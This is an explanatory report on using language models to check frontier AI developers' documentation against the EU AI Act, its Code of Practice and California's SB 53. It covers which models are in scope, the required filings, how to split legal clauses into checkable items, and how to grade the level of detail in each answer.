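# Automated checking of frontier AI model documentation against the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

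## The two laws, the filings and the people who check them

Automated checking of AI model documentation is the use of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to compare a company's documents about its AI model with what the law requires. Two laws have made this a practical task. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers many kinds of AI and requires companies behind general-purpose models to document them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and covers only the most heavily trained models. Under both laws, a regulator who wants to know how a company tested a model, or how it would protect the model from theft, starts from the company's own account. The company may have left the point out, or described it too vaguely for the regulator to learn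 anything. A checker that cannot distinguish these two failures is of limited use to anyone acting on its findings.

### Which models and companies the laws cover

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. The European Commission (the EU's executive body) explains in its answers to companies' questions that a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks competently and that other companies can build into their own products. The definition in Article 3(63), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

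Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *General FAQ* offers a proxy. A model probably qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That much computation is typical for training a model with about one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The Commission allows that a model may meet these criteria without being general-purpose, or be general-purpose without meeting them.

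The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose what it terms systemic risk. *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model should not be in the class. When the Code of Practice came out in July 2025, the chairs of its safety chapter gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of such models, in a statement available on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

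The duties apply to the provider, wherever it is based. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A business that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and it then has to document only its changes. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation duties, but they must still provide a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. This exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models.

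SB 53 is narrower in scope than the EU AI Act. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis available to legislators in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

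California's compute threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. Any frontier model on sale in the EU is therefore almost certain to be a systemic-risk model there, while a model between the two thresholds is covered only by the EU law. California's distinction between large and other developers matters just as much, but secondary accounts blur it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a think-tank explainer, lists summaries of risk assessments among the contents of every transparency report. According to the committee analysis, only large developers must include them. A checker based on the explainer would fault a smaller developer for omitting summaries it was not required to provide.

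### Which article leads to which document

Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act requires providers to draw up technical documentation containing at least the information listed in Annex XI, and to keep it current. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must give it on request to the AI Office (the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models) and to national authorities. They do not have to submit it routinely, so a complete set of documentation may go unread by officials for years.

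Article 53(1)(b) requires model providers to give documentation to downstream providers, the companies that build someone else's model into their own AI systems, even if they don't ask for it. Downstream providers need to understand what the model can and cannot do, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum they must receive. Article 53(1)(d) requires the model provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. The Commission supplied a template for this summary in the summer of 2025, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* records.

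The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary text drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, describes how a provider might meet these duties in practice. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form that combines the general items of Annexes XI and XII. Crosses beside each entry show who should get the answer. For example, the AI Office gets the exact number of parameters, while national authorities and downstream providers get only a size range. A check therefore has to account for which recipient a copy was prepared for, because a figure missing from the downstream version may properly appear in the version for the AI Office.

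The Code's safety chapter adds two more documents for systemic-risk models. The provider describes in a Safety and Security Framework how it will keep the systemic risks from its models at an acceptable level, and in a Model Report how it assessed and reduced those risks for one model. It sends both to the AI Office. The public gets a summarised version only where publication is necessary for dealing with the risks, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

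Signing the Code is optional, and signatories need not use the Form. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole text, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed. Providers that have not signed the Code must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. Their documentation can have any format, which makes it harder to process with a checker designed around the Form's headings.

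SB 53 relies mostly on public disclosure. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. A developer may include all this in a system card or model card, the descriptive document that companies already tend to publish with a new model. Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk across their models, and review it at least once a year.

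Developers may black out parts of these texts to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which the law exempts from public-records requests.

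| Document | Legal source | Who receives it | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | AI Act, Article 53(1)(a) | AI Office on request; national authorities through the AI Office | No duty to publish |
| Information for downstream providers (Annex XII) | AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) | Companies that build on the model | No duty to publish |
| Training-data summary | AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Everyone | Yes |
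| Safety and Security Framework; Model Report | AI Act, Article 55, by way of the Code | AI Office | A summary, where necessary |
| Frontier AI framework | SB 53, large developers | Everyone | Yes, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report | SB 53, all frontier developers | Everyone | Yes, apart from redactions |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | SB 53, large developers | California Office of Emergency Services | No |

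The European and Californian frameworks overlap a good deal. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote an example Safety and Security Framework based mainly on the EU Code. A developer could reuse much of such a text in California, where it must also explain how it assesses and mitigates severe risks. The same document may therefore need checking against two different lists of requirements.

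### When the duties began

The EU duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The AI Office spent that year receiving information and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so incomplete documentation is not yet a breach for some widely used older models.

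A later amendment, the AI Omnibus of 2026, postponed the main rules for *high-risk AI systems*, a separate category that includes software for recruitment or credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The official text of Articles 51 and 53, consolidated to 27 July 2026, also shows no amendments. The Commission can amend the two annexes and the computation threshold without a new act of parliament, so anyone who maintains a checker has to record which version of the law it applies.

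California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its publication duties began on 1 January 2026. In July 2026, the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) still listed the original thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. These thresholds may change. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must make its first annual recommendations on whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them.

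### Public stand-ins for confidential filings

Under these access rules, a researcher outside government can download a Californian framework and test a checker on the document the law requires, but cannot obtain an Annex XI file. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation but does not commit them to it, and Article 78 of the Act binds the authorities that receive it to confidentiality. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory public summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

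Researchers therefore turn to what companies publish anyway, especially model cards and safety policies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' practices with the measures in the Code's safety chapter. Other researchers have scored documents on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. In one such study, described in *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), Mamirov and colleagues graded 100 model cards against the AI Act's Annex IV. The cards usually included technical details but mostly lacked information on safety and interpretability.

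Results like these carry over only partly to the confidential filings. Annex IV applies to high-risk systems, so its list differs from the one in Annex XI, and many models on Hugging Face come from small developers who qualify for the open-source exemption. More fundamentally, model cards have a different purpose and different readers from the filings. A company that leaves its energy use out of the card may well have recorded it in the file it keeps for the AI Office, so even a correct report that the card lacks the figure doesn't establish whether the company complies with Annex XI. Public documents are still useful for testing how well a checker reads this kind of prose.

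### What a language model does as a checker

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. To use one as a checker, someone gives it instructions, a single requirement (an *item*) and the filing, or the parts of the filing that a search tool has selected. The model generates a reply piece by piece, typically a verdict, a short reason and the passage the verdict is based on. The process then repeats for the next item. Unlike a search for listed keywords, a language model can connect a requirement to a passage that is worded differently. But its reply is still a prediction of what a good answer would look like, and it can be fluent and wrong. The quoted passage may not be in the filing, or a second run may produce a different verdict.

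The Model Documentation Form has an entry for the energy a provider used in training, in megawatt-hours. If a filing contains nothing about energy, the item is *missing*. If it has a sentence about the company's commitment to efficient computing but no figure, the item is *vague*, and also *boilerplate*, because any developer could have filed the same sentence. If the provider openly leaves out the figure and gives a reason, such as a trade secret, the item is *withheld*. If the figure is in an appendix that the checker overlooked, the checker's flag is a *false alarm*. A provider that cannot estimate the energy because a hardware supplier has not shared the necessary data may enter "N/A" and state what kind of information it lacks, so an answer can be correct without a number.

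The most obvious reason to automate these checks is the volume of documentation. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and reading documents is only part of enforcement. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies (Global Relay, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*). If each company returned a full Model Documentation Form for just one model, with about thirty entries to judge, officials would have to make about a thousand judgments. They would also have to read safety frameworks and Model Reports. Signatories must update their documentation as a model changes and keep the old versions for ten years, so an official may have to compare several versions of the same file.

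Groups outside government have even smaller staffs and often want to compare many developers at once. Downstream providers depend on the Annex XII information for their own compliance, and can now report a model's provider to the AI Office through a dedicated channel. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than four million cards on Hugging Face and found that the few that mention the AI Act mostly state who is responsible for complying, and seldom how anyone complies. They want sharing platforms to offer automated checks and documentation templates. A checker is also useful to the companies that write the filings. WSGR Data Advisor advises providers to make sure their documentation is complete, current and internally consistent before the AI Office asks for it.

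## Turning the legal texts into a list of checkable items

A checker gives one verdict per item, but neither law is written as a list of items, so somebody first has to turn it into one. How they divide the text affects the results. Annex XI of the EU AI Act has fourteen points, and the point on training data lists about ten pieces of information in one sentence. If that sentence is treated as a single item, a filing that names the sources of the data but not its quantity gets one verdict for both, and either verdict will mislead someone.

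### What Annexes XI and XII require

Section 1 of Annex XI applies to every provider of a general-purpose model that cannot use the open-source exemption. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* first lists a general description of the model, which covers the tasks it is meant for, the kinds of AI system that can include it, the acceptable use policy, the release date and distribution methods, the architecture and number of parameters, the modality (text, images and so on) and format of inputs and outputs, and the licence.

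Next, the provider must describe in more detail how it built the model. It must explain the technical means for integrating the model into a system, and the design of the model and its training, including the reasons for key choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. It must describe the type, origin, quantity and scope of the data, how it obtained, selected and cleaned the data, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases. Finally, it must state the computational resources used in training and the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption.

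Section 2 applies only to systemic-risk models. Their providers must describe their evaluation results and how they evaluated the model, including the criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe their adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), any adaptation such as fine-tuning, and how the system's software components fit together.

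Two phrases at the top of Section 1 complicate any checklist. The documentation must contain "at least" the listed information, so a filing that includes every item is not necessarily complete. The information must also be provided "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so two providers may have to give different amounts of information under the same point. A checker can apply the list to both, but the annex doesn't specify how much to adjust the requirements for each model.

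Annex XII covers information for downstream providers, who need to make the model work in a product. It overlaps heavily with Section 1 of Annex XI but adds the model's interaction with outside hardware and software, the relevant software versions, and the maximum size of inputs and outputs, such as the context window (how much text the model can take in at once). It leaves out training computation, energy, the quantity of data and the reasons behind design choices. It also requires "a description" of the model's elements and development, where Annex XI requires "a detailed description".

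### How the Form divides the annexes into fields

The Model Documentation Form does much of the cutting already. Under eight headings, the European Commission breaks the annexes into tick-boxes, dates, numbers with a set precision, and free-text descriptions with a recommended length. The sentence on training data becomes a group of separate fields. For some information, the Form also sets a different level of precision for each recipient:

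| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Training computation | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours | Megawatt-hours | Nothing |
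| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Data type, origin and curation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Means of integration; required hardware and software | Nothing | Nothing | Description |

A checker needs more than these fields, because the Form and the annexes differ in places. Annex XI includes the technical means of integration in the documentation that authorities can request, but the Form marks that field for downstream providers only. Annex XII entitles downstream providers to the number of parameters, but the Form gives them a range. The Form omits everything in Section 2 of Annex XI, because the Code covers it in Measure 10.1 of its safety chapter. A checker based only on the Form could therefore pass documentation that contains no evaluation results for a systemic-risk model.

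Each item therefore needs two references, one to the point in the annex and one to the field in the Form. For a provider that has not signed the Code, only the annex applies. Even for a signatory, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, as the Code itself states.

The checker also needs the AI Office's request as an input, because under the Code a request covers only the fields strictly necessary for the task at hand. If officials asked only about energy and training data, omitting the licence does not make the reply incomplete. Downstream providers can ask for information beyond what the Form contains if they need it to understand the model or to comply with the Act themselves, and signatories normally have 14 days to answer.

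Outside researchers can check one of the Code's transparency items without access to confidential documents. It requires signatories to publish contact details, normally on their website, through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request documentation.

### What SB 53 requires developers to write

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in section 22757.12(a), lists ten subjects for the frontier AI framework. A large developer must describe how it approaches:

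1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice;
2. defining thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
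5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including what triggers an update and when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. securing unreleased model weights (the model's parameters) against unauthorised modification or transfer;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure that staff carry out these processes;
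10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each of the ten subjects, so the developer answers each one by describing a method. None of the ten requires a number or a test result, and a framework could cover them all without mentioning any particular model.

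The transparency report's requirements are more like fields on a form. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way for people to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output modalities, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their framework for the model.

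Some duties in the same section are harder to turn into checkable items. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, but a reader can't confirm from the framework alone that the developer implements or complies with it. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Checking whether a statement is false or misleading takes evidence from outside the document, and the exception also depends on what the developer knew.

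### Cutting a clause into items

It makes sense to split a clause into two items wherever a filing could address one half and omit the other. Subject 5 in California's list is an example. A developer might explain how it hires outside experts to look for dangerous capabilities but never mention whether outsiders test its safeguards. With a single item, a checker would probably find the passage about experts and pass the whole clause, while two items would show that the second half is missing.

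The word "or" in a legal text can mean that a company must cover both alternatives or that it may choose one. Subject 7 covers modification or transfer of the weights "by internal or external parties". A company has to defend against both hackers and its own employees, so it makes sense to treat these as two items. The "or" in the Form's field for intended uses lets the provider describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts. Splitting that field into two items would produce a false alarm on almost every correctly completed Form. Annex XI's "internal and/or external adversarial testing" also allows a provider to test only in-house.

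The list should not turn examples or options in the legal text into requirements. Annex XI mentions cleaning and filtering as examples of data curation, so a provider that used another method has nothing to report about filtering. SB 53 says that a developer's thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so tiers are optional. A language model asked to "extract all requirements" from a statute could easily list either one as a duty, so a lawyer should read the list before anyone runs the checks.

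Split this way, California's ten subjects become roughly twenty items. Subject 1 becomes three, one for each source of standards, while subject 9, on internal governance, becomes one. If a checker then reports the percentage of items a framework meets, standards count three times as much as internal governance only because of how the clauses are worded. Linking each item to its parent clause lets the checker report results by clause, which is fairer and closer to how a lawyer would argue about them.

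### Which items a machine can settle from the text

The items differ in the kind of answer they need, and so in how much a machine can decide by reading:

| Type of item | Examples | What the text alone can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fact or number | Release date; training computation | Whether the answer is there, in the right unit and precision |
| Description | Data curation; approach to third-party assessment | Whether the filing addresses the subject |
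| Conditional | Earlier models that this one modifies; justification for a changed framework | Nothing, until the checker knows whether the condition holds |
| Judgement | "Clearly and conspicuously" published; "appropriate" to the model's risk | Very little |

Facts and numbers are the easiest items to check. A language model can find the figure, and a few lines of ordinary code can then test the unit and the number of digits. The list still needs rules for ambiguous figures. For example, "5,000 megawatt-hours" may have one significant figure or four, depending on whether the provider rounded it, and the Form requires at least two. A correctly formatted number may still be false, but the checker can compare it with other numbers in the filing.

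When the law requires a description, a machine can usually tell whether the document covers the subject. To judge whether the passage is good enough, it needs a standard of detail, which the list has to supply separately. Otherwise the language model will apply an unknown standard of its own.

Conditional items are hard to check because the document often doesn't show whether the condition is met. California requires a summary of risk assessments only from large developers, but a transparency report need not state the revenue used to decide whether a developer is large. Similarly, a provider that offers its model only over the internet should enter "N/A" in the Form's field for the hardware needed to run the model. If a checker cannot tell whether the condition is met, it should return "unknown" rather than "missing", because the rule may not apply to that developer.

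Some requirements apply only if a filing has changed from an earlier version. If a large developer materially modifies its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A program can compare two versions and list every change in seconds. Deciding which changes are material takes judgement, though a model could rank them so that a person reviews those most likely to be material first.

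The list should record an item's condition and its kind of answer in separate columns, because a conditional item still requires a fact, a description or a judgement once its condition holds. Items that need judgement should stay on the list, but the checker should only collect the relevant passages for a person to assess, without giving a verdict. Conspicuousness is an exception because the evidence for it is the layout of a website, which the filing's text doesn't show.

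### Where European and Californian items only look alike

Many frontier developers must satisfy both laws, and it would save work to check a document once and copy the verdicts across. For a few items this works. A release date is a release date, although the Form requires a second one for the EU market. Most pairs that share a subject turn out to differ:

| Subject | EU | California | Can a verdict carry over? |
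|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party assessment | Annex XI: description of internal and/or external adversarial testing, where applicable | Framework: approach to using third parties. Report: how far they took part | No. In-house testing can satisfy the EU item alone |
| Security of model weights | Form: level of access customers get, which may include the weights | Framework: practices for securing unreleased weights | No. One is a fact about distribution, the other an approach to security |
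| Incident response | No item in Annex XI or XII; Article 55 has a duty to report serious incidents | Framework: approach to identifying and responding to incidents | No. A report of one incident does not describe a procedure |
| Uses of the model | Form: intended uses or restricted uses | Report: intended uses and any general restrictions | Only from California to the EU |
| Languages | Form: languages of the training data, where applicable | Report: languages the model supports | No |

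The row on model weights is the most likely to produce a false match in a search tool. The Form's field on distribution mentions "weights-level access", and another field provides for a secure hash, a digital fingerprint that shows a copy of the model is authentic. Both fields share vocabulary with California's clause on protecting weights from theft, but neither describes how the company protects them. The correct European counterpart is Article 55, which requires adequate cybersecurity for systemic-risk models. Signatories address this requirement under the Code's safety chapter.

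SB 53 also has two incident requirements that are easy to confuse. A developer must describe its process for responding to critical safety incidents in its framework, even if it has never had one. It must also report any actual incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Office's reporting mechanism covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. These report items are mostly facts and easy to check, while the framework item describes a standing process.

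Reusing a passage across the two lists is safer than reusing a verdict. If a checker has found the paragraph on outside testing for the EU item, it can start from the same paragraph for the Californian item, but it should judge that paragraph separately against the Californian requirement.

### Training compute and energy, from legal text to questions

Annex XI covers computation in point 2(d) of Section 1 and energy in point 2(e). Together they show the whole path from statute to yes-or-no question. The questions below are for the AI Office's copy of the Form:

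| Legal text | Field in the Form | Questions for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Computational resources used in training | Amount of computation | Is there a figure in floating point operations? Does it have at least two significant figures? |
| | Measurement methodology | Does the filing describe how the provider measured or estimated the figure? |
| Training time | Training time | Does the filing state which period it covers? Does it give the days elapsed? Does it give the chip-days for each type of chip? |
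| Known or estimated energy consumption | Energy used for training | Is there a figure in megawatt-hours with at least two significant figures? If not, does the field contain "N/A"? |
| | Measurement methodology | Is there a method? If the field contains "N/A", does the filing state what type of information the provider lacks? |
| | Computation used for inference | Is there a figure in floating point operations with at least two significant figures? |
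| | Measurement methodology | Does the filing describe the task that the provider measured? Does it name the hardware? |

Almost all of these are facts or short descriptions, which a machine should be able to check well. But point 2(d) ends with "other relevant details related to the training", for which the Form has no separate computation field. That phrase must either be listed as a judgement item or left off the list.

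The Form also narrows the law's requirement on energy consumption. Annex XI refers to the energy consumption "of the model", and the Form treats this as including inference, which is the running of a finished model to answer requests. Inference can use a great deal of electricity for a popular model. However, the Form replaces the energy figure for inference with the number of operations needed for a measured task, on the grounds that the energy depends on more than the model itself. A provider can therefore complete every field without stating how much energy its model uses for inference.

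Once a provider has filled in the Form, a checker can test the answers against each other. Suppose the provider enters the Form's sample values for training time, 400,000 days of use on Nvidia A100 chips and 200,000 on H100s. The common data-centre versions of these chips have maximum rated powers of about 400 and 700 watts. At full power, the A100s would use 0.4 kilowatts × 24 hours × 400,000, or 3,840 megawatt-hours, and the H100s would use 3,360, for a total of 7,200. The true figure could be lower, because chips do not always run at full power, or higher, because cooling and the rest of the machine also use electricity. But a simple program could flag a filing that reported 72 megawatt-hours, which would almost certainly contain a mistake.

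The Form lets providers enter "N/A" for training energy when they lack a supplier's data. Annex XI contains no such exception. If the energy consumption is unknown, it allows the provider to base the figure on the computational resources used, which the provider has to document anyway. A provider that enters "N/A" for energy but reports chip-days could therefore have made a rough estimate using the same arithmetic.

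Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argued that the option violates the Act's binding text and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). He first suggested that the Commission amend the Code to match the Act. The Commission declined, saying it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. He then complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

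The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. She asked the Commission to respond to the point about energy and explain why it believed it had no power to assess individual parts of the Code. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* adds that she wanted the Commission's reasoning on whether to approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU.

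The European Ombudswoman closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026. Her notice, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), is only an encouragement, and she has no power to bind the Commission or rewrite the Form. A checker's designer still has to decide how to treat an "N/A". It is safest to report two verdicts, because a single verdict would hide the legal dispute. The first would record that an "N/A" with the missing type of information is a complete answer under the Form. The second would record that the filing lacks the energy figure listed in Annex XI, and leave a lawyer to judge whether the law excuses the omission.

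The questions on method may change too. Under the Form, providers describe their own methods only "in the absence of a delegated act", a follow-up law in which the Commission could prescribe a method. The Commission has been gathering material for a common approach. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes a consultation of AI developers that ran from April to 15 May. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that it covered training, inference, hardware and performance indicators. The consultation is meant to feed into a measurement framework. If the Commission prescribes a method, the checker will have to check whether the provider followed it, instead of only whether there is any method at all.

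### Checklists that already exist

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets Commitment 8 of the Code's safety chapter, which covers how a company divides up the work of managing systemic risk, and provides a checklist for it. Under Measure 8.1, a provider must define and assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. In ordinary risk management, these correspond roughly to supervising the work, doing it, helping and monitoring those who do it, and independently confirming that it is effective. Providers must describe the allocation in their Safety and Security Framework, so a checker can look for it there.

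The report bases its checklist on legal interpretation, using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law, the purpose of the measure and general principles such as proportionality. It then draws on best practice in other safety-critical industries. This is slower than having a language model extract requirements, but it gives each item a reason that a provider can dispute. The resulting checklist combines interpretation of the Code with practical recommendations. An automated checker needs labels to distinguish the two, or it will report departures from good practice as breaches.

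Commitment 8 also contains requirements that differ widely in how easily they can be checked. Whether a framework assigns all four responsibilities under Measure 8.1 is close to a factual question. Measure 8.2 requires appropriate resources for the people who hold them, including staff, money, information and computing power. A checker can see whether the framework mentions these, but whether they are "appropriate" is a judgement. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, which cannot be established by reading documents. The report gives a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and gives only implementation priorities for the other two. California's ninth subject, internal governance, is similar but names no roles, so the four-part list would be too strict there.

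Buyers of AI have also made lists. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael et al., 2026) presents a benchmark from Bundesdruckerei, the German government's printing and identity-technology company, that compares 39 language models for use in public administration. The benchmark covers tasks such as summarising, and it also assesses provider transparency using a fixed set of questions called a "transparency matrix". The paper cites Article 53 as one reason documentation matters to public bodies. But the benchmark is meant to help them choose a model, and a buyer may reasonably care about things the law does not require, or ignore things it does. A good transparency score is therefore weak evidence of compliance with Annex XI.

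A list can also be based on the wrong part of the Act. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers open-source documentation templates for data, models and applications, refined with feedback from practitioners and tried out on cases such as a system that monitors safety on construction sites. The templates follow Article 11 and Annex IV, the rules for high-risk AI systems. They are thorough, and the paper's title refers only to "the AI Act", so a developer could easily use them for a general-purpose model by mistake. A checker built on them would then look for plans and records that Annex XI does not mention, and would not check for the energy figure in the form the Code requires.

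## How much detail each requirement demands

The list of required items does not specify how detailed each answer must be. The law sets a standard of detail for some items, but someone has to choose one for the rest, especially in California.

### The standards in the legal texts

The Model Documentation Form is the strictest about detail. Some of its fields require two significant figures or a choice among set ranges, so a checker can reject an answer such as "a moderate amount of electricity" without interpreting its wording.

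The public summary of training data only has to be "sufficiently detailed". Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, interpret that phrase using Recital 107, part of the AI Act's preamble. The recital calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", so that people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, can exercise their rights. The right amount of detail therefore depends on what those people need. For example, a photographer who suspects that a company copied her website needs to know where the company collected its images. "Publicly available web data" would be too vague for her to act on, and the settings of the company's filters would be of little use to her.

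The Commission's template breaks the summary into fields on the model, each kind of data source, and data processing. But Blankvoort and colleagues found nothing in the Commission's explanatory notice or guidelines on how to judge whether a completed summary is transparent enough.

SB 53 has no qualifier like "sufficiently". A large developer's framework must describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, and its transparency report must contain "summaries" of its risk assessments. The California Legislature encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports but expressly does not require it, so a checker can't treat best practice as the legal minimum. But in the findings at the start of the statute, the legislature complained that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient, and called for "standardized, and objective reporting".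 Findings can help a court interpret a law, but they impose no duty on a developer, and the sections that do impose duties contain no standard form.

| Filing | Standard of detail | What a vague answer means in law |
|---|---|---|
| Form, numerical fields | A set precision or range | The answer falls short of the Form |
| Annex XI, account of how the provider built the model | "A detailed description", adjusted to size and risk | Possibly a breach, which a lawyer would have to argue |
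| Training-data summary | "Sufficiently detailed" | Possibly a breach, if the people it is meant for can't use it |
| SB 53 transparency report | Plain facts, plus "summaries" for large developers | A vague fact fails; a thin summary may pass |
| SB 53 framework | A description of how the developer "approaches" a subject | Probably lawful, unless it is misleading |

### Five grades for an answer

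Because the legal consequences vary so much, it makes sense for a checker to grade an answer's detail first and assess the law separately. Five grades cover the cases. An answer can be *missing*, *boilerplate*, *vague* or *withheld*, as in the earlier example of training energy, or *specific*. A specific answer gives the facts a reader would need to act on it or test it, while a vague one describes something about this developer's practice without those facts.

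Boilerplate is an extreme kind of vagueness. It gets its own grade because, unlike a vague answer, it doesn't indicate that the developer has any practice to describe.

The table below shows five invented answers to one item from SB 53, the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk.

| Grade | Invented answer | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | "Our own red team tests every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release." | The passage is about testing, but no outsider takes part |
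| Boilerplate | "We value outside perspectives and work with trusted partners across the safety community." | It would fit any company's framework |
| Vague | "Where appropriate, we may invite biosecurity specialists to test a model before release." | It names a kind of expert and a stage, but the company could invite nobody and still have kept its word |
| Specific | "Before we release a model that reaches our High biology threshold, a laboratory with no financial stake in our company tests it for at least 15 working days. We publish the laboratory's summary." | A reader could later find out whether this happened |
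| Withheld | "An outside laboratory tests every model that reaches our High biology threshold. We have removed the test methods because they could help someone to build a weapon." | The company describes what it removed and why |

The line between vague and specific is the hardest to draw. For this item, a reader might want five facts: who does the testing, which models they test, when, with what access, and what happens to the results. The specific answer in the table leaves out access, even though it matters a great deal whether the laboratory can test the model with its safeguards switched off. Somebody has to decide whether four of the five facts are enough. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but if the checker's designer writes it down, a developer can at least dispute it.

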